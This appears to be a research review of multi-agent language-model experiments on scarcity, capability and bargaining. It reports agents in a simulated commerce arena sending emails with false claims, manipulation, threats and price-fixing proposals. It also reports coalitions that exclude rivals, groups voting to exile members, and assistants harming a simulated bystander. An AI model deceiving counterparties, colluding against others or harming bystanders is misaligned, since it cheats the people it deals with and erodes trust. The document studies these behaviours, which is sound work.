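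Estimates of automated web traffic depend heavily on what they count. *There are now more bots than humans on the internet* (Goodfellow, 2026) cites an estimate by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, that about 57% of requests for ordinary web pages in June were automated. In a post quoted by FlowingData (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, attributed the rise to agents. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a much lower figure from 51Degrees, which counted only AI bots. Neither percentage measures how much of the servers' resources the requests used.

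Most crawlers follow fixed rules. A programmer decides how fast they work and which links they follow, so heavy crawling reflects the programmer's choices. Records of heavy crawling show how automated demand can affect people, but they are only indirect evidence about agents that decide for themselves how much to take. A more useful record would show what an agent does when a server replies that it has sent too many requests. The agent might wait, look for a bulk download, or disguise itself and continue.

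The OpenAI traffic is closer to this kind of evidence because the Foundation attributes it to agents. However, the published accounts don't include the agents' instructions or show whether the agents could detect problems with the service. An agent that ignored repeated error messages would be more blameworthy than one that received normal replies while other users' queries timed out.

### What a log would have to record

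Server logs record the actual load on a site, and combined with records of errors and delays, they can show actual losses. But they rarely identify who benefited from a request. PatronView's owner measured 35,000 page loads by Anthropic's crawlers for every visitor referred to the site, a poor return for the site. The ratio doesn't count people who got a useful answer from Claude and never needed to visit.

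To support a measure of fairness, a log would have to include:

- the computing time and bandwidth that each request used, and how much capacity was free at that moment
- the program's verified operator, and whether it was collecting training data or answering someone's question
- how long each person waited, and whether the request ended in a page, an error, a block or an abandoned CAPTCHA
- any warning the program received, what it did next, and whether a cheaper source was available
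- how many people used the material it fetched

Even a complete log would lack a baseline, because it records only what happened with the programs present. Removing the programs' requests and recalculating the load would give a rough estimate of that baseline, but this assumes that people would behave the same without the programs. They may not, since drivers in the two-road experiment moved to the emptier road.

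A host could get better evidence by restricting automated traffic on randomly chosen days and comparing how long pages take to load for people on those days and on the others. If pages took 0.6 seconds on restricted days and 0.9 seconds on the others, the programs would be adding 0.3 seconds per page. For a site with a million human page loads a day, that is about 83 hours of added waiting each day. The host would need to count failed requests separately, because a page that never arrives has no loading time, and leaving it out would make an overloaded server seem faster. The host would also have to check whether programs postponed their requests to the unrestricted days, because that would make the difference exceed the programs' normal effect.

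## Experiments that vary scarcity and capability

A web server's log shows how automated programs behaved with one amount of capacity and one mix of software. To learn what would happen with less capacity or stronger agents, a researcher has to rerun the same situation and change only the capacity or only the agents.

### Changing one thing at a time

A researcher can vary the supply by putting fewer fish in the lake and running the same agents again, but other conditions may change too. In DECIDE-SIM, an agent low on power also sees a warning about a "personal crisis", so it may be responding to the warning rather than to the shortage. And if the supply is too small for everyone's needs, someone will go short however well the agents behave.

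It is harder to change only an agent's capability. Models from different companies differ in size, training text, and how their makers trained them to treat people. If the stronger model takes more of the resource, any of these differences could be the reason. A company might also train a very capable model to be so accommodating that it bargains badly.

Researchers can reduce this confound by comparing models from one family, although a company may still train its small and large models differently. They can also let the same model reason for longer, which leaves its training unchanged, or give it more powers, as in Disempower-Grid, where some assistants could freeze the bystander. But extra powers give an agent new ways to gain at others' expense, so its behaviour may change even if it has not become better at its task.

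### Seven agents and too few places

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents ran on very small language models, with at most 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In each round, an agent saw how many had tried for access recently, and its model predicted the next number. A program turned this prediction into the agent's probability of trying for access. If there was room for everyone who tried, each of them gained a point and the others lost one. If too many tried, those who had stayed out gained the point instead.

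In the simplest group, each agent decided at random whether to try to use the resource, with a probability that would fill it on average. Other groups mixed different models, learned from their results, or sorted themselves into factions. The simplest group overloaded the resource least when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, but the mixed groups that learned did better when there was room for more.

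The reversal was large at the extremes. With room for one agent, seven agents deciding by coins that come up "try" one time in seven would overload the resource in about 26% of rounds, while the groups with factions overloaded it in 91.5%. With room for six, agents using coins that come up "try" six times in seven would overload it only when all seven try, which happens in about 34% of rounds, while the learning groups had almost no overloads.

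Johnson attributes this to the agents splitting into blocs, typically two of three agents each and one agent alone. A bloc of three causes an overload when it tries for two places, but not when there are four. Overload is also an incomplete measure because it doesn't count unused places. In the groups with blocs, only three or four agents tried on average even when there was room for more, so they avoided overload partly by leaving places empty.

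Johnson also reports that some individuals benefited while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed their models' predictions won 84% of rounds. But an agent could successfully access the resource only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so nearly all of these wins were points for staying away and aren't evidence that a few agents captured the resource.

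The experiment did not vary model size systematically, so "intelligence" in the title refers mainly to mixing models, learning and forming factions. Johnson cites a separate test in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game, but that test would also concern coordination among agents, with no people competing for the places.

### Half as many jobs

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five agents earn energy by answering exam questions and lose some for every token (a word or piece of a word) they generate. An agent with no energy shuts down until another agent donates some. Larger models lose more energy per token, and the largest, with 9 billion parameters, loses one and a half times as much as those with 4 billion.

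The researchers ran the simulation for 30 days with 12 jobs a day, then with 6. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy in one version and the group's total energy in the other. The table gives the average number of days each agent was active.

| Model | Competing, 12 jobs | Competing, 6 jobs | Cooperating, 12 jobs | Cooperating, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30 | 30 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
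| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 30 | 28.8 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

Halving the number of jobs did not shorten the three smaller models' survival. The 8-billion-parameter model lasted about five fewer days, but the largest model lasted slightly longer when the agents competed. Each figure comes from only five runs, and results varied so much that even the five-day drop could be due to chance.

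Six jobs were also still enough for five agents to take one each. The cut mostly increased competition for the best-paid jobs, since agents that solved the same job had to split the reward. A shorter list may have helped, because agents spent less energy deciding what to do.

The larger models struggled mainly because thinking used so much energy. When Hansen and colleagues stopped deducting extra energy for larger models and kept the number of jobs at 12, no agent shut down. This change also halved the energy that smaller models used per token, so it made energy more plentiful for everyone, and the result does not isolate the effect of the extra deduction.

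Agents with a competitive goal never donated, whether 12 or 6 jobs were available. With a cooperative goal and 12 jobs, Gemma spent 29% of its actions donating, and almost all the group's donations went to the two larger models. Gemma shut down in two of those five runs, and in three of five with 6 jobs. A person sharing a budget with costly agents could face a similar loss if the rules put the group's total first.

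### When the lake cannot feed everyone

In the harshest setting of Rehm's fishing game, the lake's sustainable catch fell to 28 units of fish per round. The five agents needed 35 between them, so the lake could feed only four of them.

When fish were plentiful, the power to pass binding laws raised the share of groups in which nobody starved by 22.5 percentage points. In the harshest setting, it raised the share by only 2.5 points, from no groups to one in 40. The gain when fish were plentiful is uncertain. A difference that large had a 3.5% probability of arising by chance when considered alone, but 21% after Rehm corrected for six comparisons.

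Under the fatal shortage, a group could save all five members only by using fish it had stored. Otherwise someone had to leave or starve. The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member, then voted them down. Across all three levels of supply, only 1.6% of proposals passed when a preview named the agent who would be removed. In a separate test with one fixed law, agents voted in favour 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later.

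Under fatal shortage, starting the group with a reserve of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, and so did giving the agents more time to reason. With the reserve, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by redistributing it. With more reasoning time, all eleven successful groups exiled a member. Rehm's main measure counts both outcomes as success because it records whether anyone starved and does not treat exile as starvation.

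That would be a serious omission in a test with people, because agents with a majority could preserve the fishery by voting out a person and still get a perfect score. They might be less willing to remove one of their own. Qwen 3.5 122B approved 85% of its own removal laws when the preview named another agent, but only 3% when the preview named Qwen itself.

### Low stock and misleading emails

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of scarcity in the vending-machine Arena. They classified 2,583 agent-to-agent emails from 20 simulated years. About 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. The odds of such an email were 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for that game.

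An odds ratio of 1.58 does not mean 58% more emails. If the rate were 12% with normal stock, it would rise to about 18% with low stock. The estimate also depended on which language model classified the emails:

| Classification | Odds ratio for low stock | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.36 | 0.94 to 1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.31 | 0.90 to 1.92 |
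| Only emails that all three flagged | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.70 |

All the intervals except the first include 1, the odds ratio that would mean no difference. But the association remained statistically significant when Li and colleagues used a majority vote of the three judges. It also held when they compared each agent with itself at different times, so it isn't just due to dishonest agents tending to run out of stock.

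Nobody changed the agents' stock, however, so this is not an experiment on scarcity. A difficult week could cause both empty shelves and careless emails. About 65% of the flagged emails contained checkable false claims, and the main judge found no stated intent to mislead in the available reasoning for any of them. An agent short of stock may be lying to get goods, or it may have lost track of what it has paid and sent. A recipient that relies on the claim is worse off in either case, but the remedies would differ.

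More capable models, as measured by earnings in the single-agent version, were no more or less likely to send improper emails, and the study found no evidence that they singled out weaker models.

### Stronger buyers and sellers

Price bargaining gives clearer evidence about capability. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. They tested six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and larger versions generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

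They also matched three weaker models against DeepSeek-R1. In the deals they compared, buyers with a weaker agent paid roughly 2% more than buyers using DeepSeek-R1, and sellers with a weaker agent received 9.5% less. The seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the price because the goods still cost the same. If something costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 9.5% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50.

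A study of supply contracts at first seems to point the other way. In Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. The goods cost $30 each to make and resell for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The researchers paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles:

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's average share of the surplus | Buyer's average profit | Seller's average profit |
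|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | $655 | $777 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | $562 | $931 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | $824 | $680 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | $607 | $926 |

The most balanced deals came from a GPT-5.2 buyer facing a GPT-5-mini seller. Sellers did better in the other three pairings, so the stronger buyer brought the split close to half by taking more for itself. The near-even split therefore isn't evidence that the stronger model was fairer. As a seller, it left the buyer with only 35.2%.

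When both sides start with GPT-5-mini, switching one side to GPT-5.2 raises their combined profit but leaves the other side worse off. If the seller switches, the seller gains $154 and the buyer loses $93. If the buyer switches instead, the buyer gains $169 and the seller loses $97. Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, found an effect in the same direction with real belongings.

This pattern did not hold across companies. When the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with one another, Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 67% of the surplus as buyer and 48% as seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as seller, although it created nearly as much total surplus as the others when it bargained with a copy of itself. A researcher who compared Qwen3-Max with a weaker model from another company could easily conclude that more capable sellers keep less of the surplus.

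Liang and Xu also varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering. More reasoning led to faster agreements but did not detectably change how the two sides split the surplus. More reasoning therefore does not seem to increase GPT-5.2's advantage over GPT-5-mini.

Greater capability did prevent some mistakes that hurt an agent's own principal. In deals between copies of the same model, the weakest tier agreed to a loss for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the strongest tier, even though the prompts had told the agents to reject such deals.

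### Instructions, information and opponents

Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's payoff would shrink with every round of delay. In the GPT pairings, the buyer's share was about 67% when the seller's payoff shrank faster and 26% when the buyer's did. Swapping the two models between roles changed the buyer's share by only 17 points. In Project Deal, by contrast, asking for aggressive bargaining had no clear effect once Anthropic accounted for asking prices. Such a request affects an agent's manner but, unlike Liang and Xu's instructions, doesn't change what each side stands to lose by waiting.

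Different instructions cannot explain why the stronger models did better. Liang and Xu gave both GPT models the same prompts for each role, and Anthropic assigned models at random, so people with demanding instructions were no more likely to get Opus.

Private information doesn't explain GPT-5.2's advantage over GPT-5-mini well either. The buyer was always the informed side in the supply contracts, yet GPT-5.2 also did better as the uninformed seller. Having more information may not even help the side that has it. In one test in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), telling only the seller about the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's score by 0.07, while the seller's fell slightly. The sellers could tell what the buyer wanted, but they conceded it without getting enough in return.

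The opponent's strength affects how much an agent gains. A GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9% of the surplus from a copy of itself and 52.3% from GPT-5-mini, so tests between copies can hide an agent's advantage. An agent may bargain in much the same way with everyone and gain more from opponents who give in. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that an agent's own model explained two to eight times as much of the variation in its bargaining behaviour as the type of simulated opponent it faced.

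### Private deals on top of an auction

Agents can also gain an advantage by making arrangements with one another. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of five coding agents that shared one machine. Each agent had to rebuild a program before a private deadline but could run code only during its turn. For each turn, the agents bid credits, explained their requests and could send one another private messages. They then voted on the order, with instructions to decide mainly by the bids.

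Some agents added rules of their own. They agreed to take turns, repaid earlier favours and gave up a good place to keep a promise. One explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." The table shows how often agents did these things during one task.

| Model | Rounds with a coalition forming (%) | Rounds with a coalition excluding a rival (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 27 | 0 |
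| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 |

An exclusionary coalition gives its favoured member a turn even when a rival has a similar request and is in a similar position. In a mixed group, a user whose agent ran on Haiku might therefore bid as much as anyone and still wait behind agents that had agreed to help one another. Kumar, Abebe and colleagues raise this possibility for users of cheaper models, but they tested only groups in which every agent ran on the same model.

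Those users could fare better than the researchers fear. Opus 5 agents sometimes yielded to an agent close to its deadline, which might benefit a cheaper agent. The study also hasn't established whether the private arrangements improved or worsened the group's overall results.

It also does not show that greater capability alone produces coalitions. The models that formed them were newer as well as stronger, and their makers may have trained them differently. The cheaper models did not form coalitions even when they reasoned more. GLM-5.3's coalitions disappeared when agents could not remember earlier rounds, so an operator might be able to limit coalitions by limiting what agents remember.

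A direct test would put one weaker agent among four stronger ones, hold all their bids fixed, and compare waiting times with private messages on and off. If the weaker agent waited longer only when the others could message privately, deals made in those messages would be the likely cause.

### The direction of each effect

The table covers studies that varied either the supply or an agent's size, model version, reasoning or powers. It also includes the study by Li and colleagues, which compared naturally occurring levels of stock. It leaves out studies that only ranked different companies' models, because these cannot separate the effects of capability from those of training.

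| Study | What varied | Who bore the cost | Direction of the effect | Did people take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues (Gathering) | Supply of apples; size of the network | The rival agent | More attacks with fewer apples or larger networks | No |
| Mohammadi and Yavari (DECIDE-SIM) | Starting power and shared battery | People mentioned in the prompt | Some models took more when short, others did not | No |
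| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | How fast the energy reserve regrew | All four households | Greater depletion with slower regrowth | No |
| Johnson | Number of places; mix of models and learning | Agents that tried during an overload | Mixing and learning hurt when places were few and helped when they were plentiful | No |
| Hansen and colleagues | Number of jobs | Mainly one larger model | Little or no effect on the other four | No |
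| Rehm | Supply of fish; reasoning | Agents that starved or that the group removed | Laws helped less under shortage; reasoning helped groups survive by removing members | No |
| Li and colleagues | Level of stock, without intervention | Agents that relied on the emails | More improper emails with low stock, but uncertain with other judges | No |
| Yang and colleagues (Disempower-Grid) | The assistant's powers | The simulated bystander | Harm at every level, in 27% to 96% of layouts | No |
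| Borah | One player's power over the pool | The other players | More over-use for most models | No |
| Piatti and colleagues; Curvo and colleagues | Size of the model | The whole group | Larger models usually preserved the lake longer | No |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Reasoning before choosing a road | Agents on the crowded road | Less crowding for one model; reasoning did not prevent it in another | Not in these runs |
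| Zhu and colleagues | Size of the model | The side with the weaker agent | Better prices for the larger model | No |
| Liang and Xu | Strength of the model; reasoning | The side with the weaker agent | A larger share for the stronger model within a family; none from extra reasoning | No |
| Anthropic (Project Deal) | Opus or Haiku as the agent | People with Haiku | Better prices with Opus | Yes |
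| Kumar, Abebe and colleagues | Version of the model; memory | Agents outside a coalition | More coalitions in newer models with memory | No |

All three studies that compared stronger and weaker agents from the same model family in price bargaining found that the stronger agents tended to get their principals better prices. This pattern does not carry over to every shared resource. For example, larger models often did better at preserving a lake, even though they might also be better at taking the most from a sale.

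The effect of scarcity was less consistent. It depended on whether the supply could still meet everyone's needs, what the agents' goals were, and whether they had savings or a way to coordinate. A shortage can make conflict unavoidable without determining who loses.

Only Project Deal measured how much a difference in agent capability cost real people, and it did not vary scarcity. A second office market could do both by randomly assigning stronger or weaker agents to ten interested buyers and offering them either ten identical items or only two. If people with the weaker agent got a much smaller share of the items when only two were available, scarcity would have made agent capability affect who gets an item as well as the price they pay.
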